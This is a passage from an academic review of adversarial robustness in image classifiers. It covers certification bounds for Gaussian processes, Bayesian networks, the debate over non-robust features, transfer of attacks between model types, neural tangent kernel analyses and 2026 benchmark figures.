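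The hybrid's error grew much more slowly under the fast gradient sign method. Bradshaw and colleagues suspected that the curved boundary had weakened the attack, so they also tested the hybrid on images made to attack the ordinary network. The hybrid made more errors on these than on images made to attack it, which suggests that the direct attack had missed some errors. It still beat the ordinary network and roughly matched a deeper one. For large perturbations, the hybrid's class probabilities became nearly uniform, a sensible response to unfamiliar images.

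They then ran Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack on 1,000 MNIST images. It succeeded on every image against the ordinary network but failed on 381 against the hybrid. The successful perturbations were also larger for the hybrid, by 0.529 on average with pixels scaled from −1 to 1.

The 381 failures match one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues later listed, because an attack with no fixed budget should always succeed eventually. Bradshaw and colleagues caution that they used the attack's default settings without tuning. The attack also needs the scores that enter a softmax, which the hybrid lacks, so they reconstructed substitutes from its output probabilities. Those probabilities level off at 0.999, where they may change too little to guide the search.

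On CIFAR-10, the advantage was smaller. The attack failed on 207 of 1,000 images, and the successful perturbations were only 0.071 larger on average, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Bradshaw and colleagues describe both models as very fragile against the one-step attack on these images.

A better attack could exploit the fact that the hybrid's Gaussian process measures how familiar an input is by the network's features, not its pixels. If a small change to the pixels moves the features into the middle of another class's training examples, the variance there is low and the hybrid predicts the wrong class with low uncertainty.

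### Certifying a region step by step

A failed attack doesn't rule out adversarial examples, so several researchers have tried to prove robustness instead. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, compute the lowest and highest class probability that a Gaussian process classifier gives anywhere in a box around an input. In a two-class problem, the box contains no adversarial example if the lowest probability of the predicted class is above 50%.

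The method works as follows:

1. **Bound each kernel value.** Over the box, the similarity to each training point lies between two simple functions. For the Gaussian kernel, these are linear in the squared distance: a tangent lies below the curve and a chord above it.
2. **Bound the mean.** The mean is a weighted sum of kernel values. Taking the lower function for positive coefficients and the upper one for negative coefficients gives a sum of one-variable quadratics, and a formula gives its minimum over the box.
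3. **Bound the variance.** A convex quadratic programme gives an upper bound. The exact lower bound is NP-hard to compute, so the method solves a series of linear programmes, about two per training point, for a safe approximation.
4. **Convert to probabilities.** With the probit link, the formula for the class probability turns these limits directly into limits on the probability. For other links, the method divides the possible values of the hidden function into intervals and adds up a bound for each.
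5. **Split and repeat.** Evaluating the classifier at any point in the box shows how low the probability really gets there. If the proved minimum is much lower than this, the method splits the box in two and bounds each part separately.

This procedure is called branch and bound. In a one-dimensional example, the two training points that are one length scale apart lie at 0.5 (labelled +1) and −0.5 (labelled −1), and the attacker can move an input at 1 by up to 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, the bounds here use the extreme of each kernel value over the interval instead of a linear function. The lower bound on the mean is 0.49. Splitting the interval into two raises it to 0.80, and into four to 0.92, while the true minimum is 1.00. The first bound is loose because it combines the kernel values for an input as far as possible from one training point and as close as possible to the other,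 and no single input is both.

Blaas and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks below any chosen tolerance after finitely many steps, and a user who stops early still has a valid but looser bound. The main limitation is the computation required, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change. Halving the range of every pixel once gives 1,024 boxes for 10 pixels and about $10^{236}$ for 784.

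### What these certificates have covered

Blaas and colleagues accordingly kept their experiments small, using a two-dimensional artificial dataset, spam with 11 of its 57 features, and MNIST 3s and 8s shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. On the digits, the attacker could change at most 10 selected pixels. With each pixel allowed to move by 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.025 on the probability, the average computation time on a laptop rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds when the attacker could change more than seven pixels. When each pixel could move by only 0.125, the computation for ten pixels took a few seconds.

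Within those limits, the method also found adversarial examples on the artificial data and on two digits where the one-step gradient attack of Grosse and colleagues found none, even when that attack could move the selected pixels across their whole range. In the artificial case, the gradient at the input pointed away from the boundary. The accuracies that Grosse and colleagues measured with the same attack may therefore be too high.

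Blaas and colleagues also compared two standard approximations for Gaussian process classification by measuring how far the class probability could move within a region, using 50 test inputs per dataset. It moved about a fifth as far with expectation propagation as with the cruder Laplace approximation on the artificial data and the digits, and slightly less far on spam. Expectation propagation was also closer to a slow sampling method used as the reference, so they conclude that a more accurate posterior makes the model more robust.

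The measurement does not quite support that conclusion. A probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes even when the underlying score changes a lot, so a more confident model can look more stable even if its decision boundary is no further from the inputs.

Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to regression, more kernels and sparse models, which summarise the training set by a few points. They found that sparse models generally became more robust with more training data when the number of summary points stayed fixed. For regression, only the bound on the mean matters. Computing this bound requires nothing specific to Gaussian processes, so the same approach could also certify the sign of an SVM or kernel ridge regression score if the kernel is smooth enough. But the image experiments on kernel machines let the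 attacker change all 784 pixels, far more than branch and bound has handled here.

Smith, Grosse and colleagues derived a bound for an attacker who can change only a few inputs but can change those a lot. The bound holds over the whole input space, so it does not need a separate calculation around each test input. Patanè and colleagues object that it covers only two classes and uses only the mean, ignoring the model's uncertainty. With two classes, ignoring the uncertainty matters little for checking whether the predicted class can change, because the sign of the mean determines the class, but it matters more if a user acts on the probability.

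### Bounds on the probability that a function changes

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, so one can also ask how likely it is that a function drawn from it changes sharply near an input. Cardelli and colleagues bound the probability that such a function drops by more than $\delta$ somewhere in a region $T$ around $x$:

$$\Pr\big\{\exists\,x'\in T:\ f(x)-f(x')>\delta\big\}.$$

The variance at individual points is not enough to determine the probability that a whole region is safe. If ten independent points are each safe with probability 0.85, all ten are safe with probability only 0.20. A region contains infinitely many points, though the function's values at neighbouring points are strongly correlated.

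The calculation starts from the allowed drop $\delta$ and subtracts two amounts. One is the largest drop in the mean over the region. The other is a bound on the expected size of the largest random fluctuation around the mean, which comes from a result called Dudley's entropy integral. If the remainder $\eta$ is positive, the Borell–TIS inequality limits the probability to

$$e^{-\eta^2/(2\xi)},$$

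where $\xi$ is the highest variance of the change $f(x)-f(x')$ in the region. With $\eta=0.3$ and $\xi=0.01$, the limit is about 1%. If $\eta$ is zero or negative, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Cardelli and colleagues applied this to a Gaussian process trained on 1,000 MNIST images, using the kernel of an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers. They examined 14 patches on three digits and let each pixel in a patch change by up to 0.05 or 0.15. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly doubled the bound on the probability for some patches but made little difference for others.

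The bound's looseness could be checked only in a two-dimensional regression problem, by drawing 10,000 functions and evaluating each on a grid of 2,025 points. The bound was closer to the sampled estimate where the variance was low. A fine enough grid for image patches would need far too many points, so these experiments don't show how loose the bounds on digits are.

This guarantee also differs in kind from the one Blaas and colleagues give. A deployed classifier normally averages over the functions to give one prediction. A few of the functions may change sharply near an input while the averaged prediction stays the same, so a high probability here does not mean the classifier has an adversarial example.

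Maeshima and Otsuka (2024) bound the probability that an attack on a Gaussian process classifier succeeds, using the perturbation size, the kernel, and the distance between the two closest training points with different labels. The bound requires no assumption about the data distribution. Because it depends on the closest pair, one mislabelled near-duplicate can weaken it for the whole dataset.

### Bayesian neural networks

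A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and it averages the predictions of many networks sampled from that distribution. The spread of those predictions measures uncertainty, as the variance does in a Gaussian process.

The low-variance attack that Grosse and colleagues designed for Gaussian processes in 2018 also transfers to Bayesian neural networks. They chose Gaussian processes partly because the uncertainty of a Bayesian network changes too erratically for an attacker to optimise easily. The Bayesian networks misclassified many of the attack's examples with high confidence and low uncertainty. They were generally less certain when fooled by examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network. Testing with only that attack would therefore overstate how well uncertainty works as a defence.

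In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), Carbone, Wicker and colleagues argue that Bayesian averaging can protect a network from these attacks. Their theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, exact Bayesian inference, and unlimited data lying on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. Every network with appreciable probability then fits the data perfectly, so the loss has no slope along the surface. The data do not determine the slope in directions that leave the surface, but each network has an equally probable counterpart with the opposite slope in those directions. These slopes cancel, so the average gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

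The Gaussian process with a flat subspace behaves similarly, since moving off the subspace cannot change the sign of its mean. But the theorem for networks is weaker, because it concerns only the gradient at the data. As with gradient masking, a zero gradient does not rule out an adversarial example a short distance away. The theorem also relies heavily on unlimited data. With a finite training set, the model can be wrong at some places on the surface, and an attacker can move the input there.

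In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues found that trained Bayesian networks were highly vulnerable to standard gradient attacks, even when trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the exact Bayesian answer more closely than the usual methods. The networks' uncertainty did not reliably expose the attacks either. The researchers attribute some earlier reports of robustness to experimental mistakes. Their results are strong evidence that practical Bayesian networks do not have the protection the theorem describes, but they do not refute the theorem, because no trained network has infinite width or unlimited data.

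## Experiments on learned features and on attacks that transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools a model of a different kind, which suggests a shared cause. One possible cause is the data. If images contain patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter, any model trained only for accuracy can become more accurate by using them. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on deep networks. The evidence about other models comes from transfer experiments and from the kernels that describe very wide networks.

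### Features that predict the label but are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

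$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the condition on the left. Ordinary training rewards a model for using such a feature as much as for using a robust one.

Even a linear model can depend on non-robust features. Suppose each input has two normally distributed coordinates. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second coordinate alone predicts the class correctly 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the first, so the most accurate classifier gives the second coordinate 40 times as much weight.

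| Linear classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a Euclidean budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, using both coordinates | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Using only the first coordinate | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The more accurate classifier has a strongly tilted boundary, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but overfitting did not cause the tilt. This classifier is the best possible one for clean data, and more training examples would not change it.

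Ilyas and colleagues analyse Gaussian problems of this kind. They attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's Euclidean distance and a distance that measures each change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. In their analysis, adversarial training makes the model act as if the data varied more in every direction, which lowers the weight on coordinates like the second one here.

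### Training on images stripped of non-robust features

Nobody has a list of the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues treated the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a convolutional network with 50 layers) as the features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they started from another training image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the first image. They gave the new image the first image's label. Any feature that the robust network does not use should then come from the unrelated starting image, so it should not help predict the label.

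They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. As a control, they repeated the procedure using an ordinarily trained network to select the features. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, with perturbation budgets measured in Euclidean distance.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
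| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller perturbation budget. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a network's vulnerability depends on the dataset as well as the training method.

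Training on the rebuilt images gave much less robustness than adversarial training, so the experiment does not show that adversarial training only removes non-robust features. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. On rebuilt test images, robust accuracy at the smaller budget was 62.5%. The robust network was also used to make the training images, so it may have passed on its behaviour in some way other than by filtering features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They got the same results when the new network had a different architecture, so the images did not simply encode the old network's weights.

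### Training on images with apparently wrong labels

A second experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class. They then labeled the image as that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat went into the new training set labeled as a cat, although a person would still see a dog.

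The new class was either random or, by a fixed rule, the one after the original class. The table shows how well a network trained on these images classified ordinary, correctly labeled test images. Restricted ImageNet is a set of photographs in nine broad groups, such as dogs and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
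| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, every class moved to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content of its training images predicts the wrong label. A network that learned only "label dogs as the next class" would get almost every ordinary image wrong, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from what the perturbations added. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, accuracy under the fixed rule was only 5.8%.

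These results are difficult to explain by overfitting or by random weights left over from initialisation. If the perturbations exploited only such accidents in one network, another network trained on them would not learn to classify new photographs.

### Leaked cues, and perturbations that teach nothing

The altered images might also contain faint traces of robust features. Altering an image of a dog so that it is classified as an aeroplane, for example, could make the background slightly bluer. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the new classes were random. This objection is weaker for the fixed rule, because the robust features in each training image then mostly point to the wrong class.

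Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such useful features. Nakkiran trained one network $f$ to attack and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, of the same design. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target class $t$, the attack minimises

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other networks' predictions correct. The table compares this method with ordinary projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of at most 8/255 in max norm. The last two rows show results from Nakkiran's repeat of the training experiment, with every class shifted to the next.

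| Measurement | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the altered images: accuracy on correct test labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: accuracy on labels moved to the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new network learned the visible content of the images and the rule for moving the labels, but almost nothing from the perturbations.

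Nakkiran also built a problem in which every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand max-norm changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of them. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image, although the network had still been robust after one pass through the data. The data have no fragile pattern that predicts the class, so the failure came from fitting wrong labels, as in the theorems on interpolation.

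In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that Nakkiran's examples support their explanation of transfer, because a new network also learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer.

They also argued that networks trained under the fixed rule learn more from the perturbations than from the visible content. Nakkiran's results only partly support this. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, accuracy was higher on the correct labels (33.2%) than on the moved labels (27.3%), but in the table's max-norm results it was higher on the moved labels.

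### Are these features useful outside supervised learning?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can predict labels without being informative in any wider sense. For example, a small sticker added to every training image of a cat would predict the label. They built robust and non-robust datasets by matching activations, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, and used them to train networks in four ways. One was ordinary supervised learning. In the other three, which use no labels, a network learns to match two altered versions of the same image, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove noise.

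To score the result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 under supervised learning but 0.14 when the network learned to remove noise. They also found that adversarial examples made for a network trained in one of these ways rarely fooled networks trained in another.

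They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it, because their claim concerns models trained to predict labels. All the models compared in this report are trained that way. A network that has to reproduce an image may ignore a faint pattern simply because the visible content matters more for that task.

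Li and colleagues also dispute the robustness gained from the rebuilt images. Networks trained on these images had little robustness under AutoAttack with a max-norm budget. The two results can both be right, because Ilyas and colleagues had tested Euclidean perturbations, with up to 2,500 attack steps. The networks were robust to small Euclidean changes, but their robustness did not extend far beyond them.

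### Transfer between different kinds of model

If different models use the same fragile features, adversarial examples should transfer between them. Szegedy and colleagues had already found transfer between linear models and networks. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested five kinds of model on MNIST: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the labels of the most similar training images.

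They made adversarial images for each model and tried them on all the others. The full set of results is a five-by-six table, with a majority vote of the five models as an extra target. Its main results are:

| Target | Images made for | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Logistic regression | 91.4% |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 87.4% |
| Majority vote | Logistic regression | 44.1% |
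| Decision tree | Each of the five models | 47.2% to 89.3% |
| Convolutional network | Each of the five models | 0.8% to 38.3% |

Transfer was common but very uneven. The network seemed the hardest to fool, but its range includes images made for the network itself, so the attack was weak even with full access. Papernot and colleagues used the one-step gradient-sign attack with a max-norm limit of 0.25, and a stronger search would probably have fooled the network much more often. The perturbations made for the decision tree were about a tenth as large as the others, because that attack had no adjustable size, so they provide little evidence about how well attacks on trees transfer.

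In another test, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Adversarial images transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94% and between networks at rates of at least 49%. Transfer was weaker among SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Transfer also makes practical attacks possible. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and trained a logistic regression model to imitate their answers. Adversarial images made for this substitute fooled Amazon's classifier 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9% of the time.

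### Gradient alignment and model complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula for the damage a transferred attack does. The attacker crafts the perturbation on a surrogate model and uses it against a target. Let $\hat g$ and $g$ be the gradients of their losses at the input. Under a Euclidean budget, the attacker moves the input by $\varepsilon\hat g/\|\hat g\|$. To a first approximation, this raises the target's loss by

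$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|$, so $\cos\theta$ is the share of the damage that survives transfer. Two unrelated directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.4 already makes a transferred attack ten times as damaging as a random one.

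The formula doesn't account for how much a surrogate's loss depends on its training examples, so Demontis and colleagues also measured how much the loss varies between surrogates trained on different samples. If it varies a lot, an attack may settle in a dip or peak that only the surrogate used to craft it has.

They tested these ideas on MNIST 8s and 9s, training target and surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images. The models were linear SVMs, SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, neural networks and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. They trained each in a more complex and a simpler version, mostly by changing the strength of regularisation. Two patterns emerged:

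- **Simpler targets were harder to fool** than more complex ones trained with the same algorithm, and they had smaller gradients.
- **Simpler surrogates produced attacks that transferred better**, even when the attacker had only a fifth as much training data.

Demontis and colleagues found that the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients predicted how well an attack transferred. Regularisation and distortion had varied together in the 2013 table of Szegedy and colleagues. Demontis and colleagues limited every attack to the same distortion, and attacks made on regularised surrogates still transferred better.

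Random forests were easy to fool with images made for most other models. One tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on Android malware, where the attacker could change only a few features. The kind of limit on the attacker's changes can therefore matter as much as the kind of model.

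### Why transfer does not prove equal vulnerability

Suppose two models A and B are nearly linear around an input. The input is 0.5 from A's decision boundary and 2 from B's, and the models' gradients are 60 degrees apart. A perturbation along one model's gradient, when transferred to the other, moves the input only half its length along the target's gradient.

| Attack made for | Length needed to fool A | Length needed to fool B |
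|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

With a budget of 2.5, attacks on B transfer to A, but attacks on A do not transfer to B. With a budget of 5, every attack succeeds, so a transfer table would show no difference between the models, even though A is four times as easy to fool directly. Transfer experiments are therefore more informative when the budget is small enough to reveal differences between the models.

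Demontis and colleagues warn against using gradient size to compare the vulnerability of different algorithms, because gradient size depends on a model's complexity, and complexity is specific to each kind of model. In their tests, weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. They also found that nonlinear classifiers tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones.

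Transfer shows that different models respond to similar changes in the input. Ilyas and colleagues link this to shared features. They trained networks with five architectures on the images with moved labels, made by attacking a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these images. But models would also respond similarly if they all had a nearly linear part in common, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, so transfer alone is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

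### An attack computed from the neural tangent kernel

For very wide networks, theory predicts a closer match than transfer between unrelated models. If the weights barely move during training, the network is approximately a kernel machine with the NTK, and the two should have the same adversarial examples. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this prediction. For two classes, their attack takes one gradient-sign step on the kernel's prediction $f_t$ after training time $t$:

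$$x_{\text{adv}}=x-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f_t(x)\big),\qquad \nabla f_t(x)=\nabla\mathbf{k}(x)^\top\,\mathbf{K}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta t\mathbf{K}}\big)Y.$$

The symbols have the same meaning as in the early-stopping formula for the NTK, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The trained weights do not appear, so anyone who knows the architecture and the training data can compute the attack before training begins.

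Tsilivis and Kempe trained wide networks with one hidden layer on tasks from MNIST and from CIFAR-10 images of cars and aeroplanes. The width and a small learning rate kept the weights close to their starting values. The gradients of the network and the kernel pointed in very similar directions throughout training. Attacks computed from the kernel lowered the network's accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the network's own gradients, and both eventually brought it to 0%.

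In this regime, a network and a kernel machine share a vulnerability that does not depend on feature learning. The result does not cover networks trained in the usual way, whose weights change much more. Tsilivis and Kempe call for a broader study across architectures and datasets.

### Robust and non-robust features in a kernel

The kernel also gives a concrete list of features. Let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of $\mathbf K$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. After training to convergence, the prediction is the sum of one term for each eigenvector:

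$$f(x)=\sum_i f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\mathbf{k}(x)^\top v_i\,v_i^\top Y.$$

An example with two training points shows why the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix matter for robustness. Suppose the kernel value between the two points is 0.9, and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the kernel values between a new input and each point. If both labels are +1, only the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.9 contributes, and the prediction is $0.53\,(k_1+k_2)$. If the labels are +1 and −1, only the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1 contributes, and the prediction is $10\,(k_1-k_2)$. Fitting opposite labels to two similar inputs requires a large coefficient, which also magnifies small changes by an attacker.

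Tsilivis and Kempe treated each $f^{(i)}$ as a separate classifier and measured its accuracy with and without a one-step attack. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust. Some of these were easy to interpret. The fourth seemed to follow an image's dominant colour, and the fifth seemed to follow horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label but failed under attack, and these looked random to a person. The leading features were similar across seven different kernels.

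This is more direct evidence for useful, non-robust features than the training experiments provide, because one can write each feature down and test it. It is also consistent with the theorems on early stopping, since gradient descent fits the features with the largest eigenvalues first. However, Tsilivis and Kempe count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack stays clearly above zero, which is a lenient standard.

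Tsilivis and Kempe tried deleting the non-robust features, but no subset they kept gave both useful accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues had done better by rebuilding images from a robust network's features, probably because adversarial training creates robust features that an ordinary kernel lacks.

### Where the fixed kernel stops fitting

To see what adversarial training changes, Tsilivis and Kempe trained a deep convolutional network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and recomputed its tangent kernel from the current weights during training. The kernel changed substantially under both standard and adversarial training, so the fixed NTK does not describe this network.

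Under adversarial training with a max-norm budget of 8/255, the kernel moved further from its starting point than under ordinary training but settled much earlier. It ended up orders of magnitude smaller, and its 20 largest eigenvalues accounted for a larger share of its overall size. The network had learned a different measure of similarity, which gave more weight to the leading features.

The fixed kernel therefore does not describe the early phase of training, when the robust features appear. A kernel taken after the first few epochs may describe the rest of adversarial training reasonably well, because the network's kernel hardly changes after that.

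Feature learning made the recursive feature machines of Yadav and colleagues easier to fool at larger perturbation budgets, but it accompanied greater robustness in the adversarially trained network here. The results probably differ because the recursive machines learned features for accuracy on clean inputs, while the network learned them for accuracy under attack.

### Packing many features into few dimensions

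Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a cause inside the network. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose that each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and that the layer's state is the sum of these directions weighted by the features' activations $a_i$. Reading off feature $j$ then gives

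$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from other features, and it cannot be zero for every feature because there are more features than dimensions. Ordinary inputs activate only a few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, with signs chosen so that their effects add up. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1 and the attacker activates each by 0.1, feature $j$ appears to have an activation of 1. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features.

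Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, is linked to adversarial vulnerability. They used small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These models represent more features when each feature is zero in most inputs. Across 30 models, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except when pairs of features shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

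The evidence from a real network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. But this measure is indirect, and nobody has a way to change superposition in such a network and test whether its robustness changes as a result.

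*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 dimensions, which is a reason to expect superposition in practice. A network with ten classes does not need superposition at its output, so an explanation based on superposition would have to rely on earlier layers.

Reduced superposition could also be partly an effect of robustness, rather than only a cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and so less superposition. In its experiments, the dropped features had more interference on average than those the network kept. On this view, superposition and the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues are parts of one explanation.

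Superposition cannot be the cause of adversarial examples in every kind of model. A two-class linear classifier computes a single score directly from the pixels, with no hidden layer in which features could interfere, yet Goodfellow and colleagues fooled one on 99% of digits. At most, superposition makes networks more vulnerable.

### How robust the best networks are in 2026

Adversarial training still produces the most robust networks on the standard benchmarks, but they remain far from perfect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. The table gives the most robust model for each set of images and the highest clean accuracy of any ordinary model.

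| Images | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Max, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Max, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | Max, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet figure is 15 points higher than the 47% that Qin and colleagues reported at the same budget in 2019. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress may have slowed since then, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

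Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Some of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary models use better architectures. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models with the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the images and the norm.

These networks resist the kind of perturbation they were trained against, but often not other kinds. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. It also reports that when researchers retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, most had robust accuracy more than 10 points lower than originally claimed. The leaderboard figures already include that correction.

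No comparable figures exist for kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues tested their kernel machines mainly on small grey-scale images and used only pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, so we cannot tell from their results whether a kernel machine could match the best adversarially trained networks on photographs that are harder to classify.
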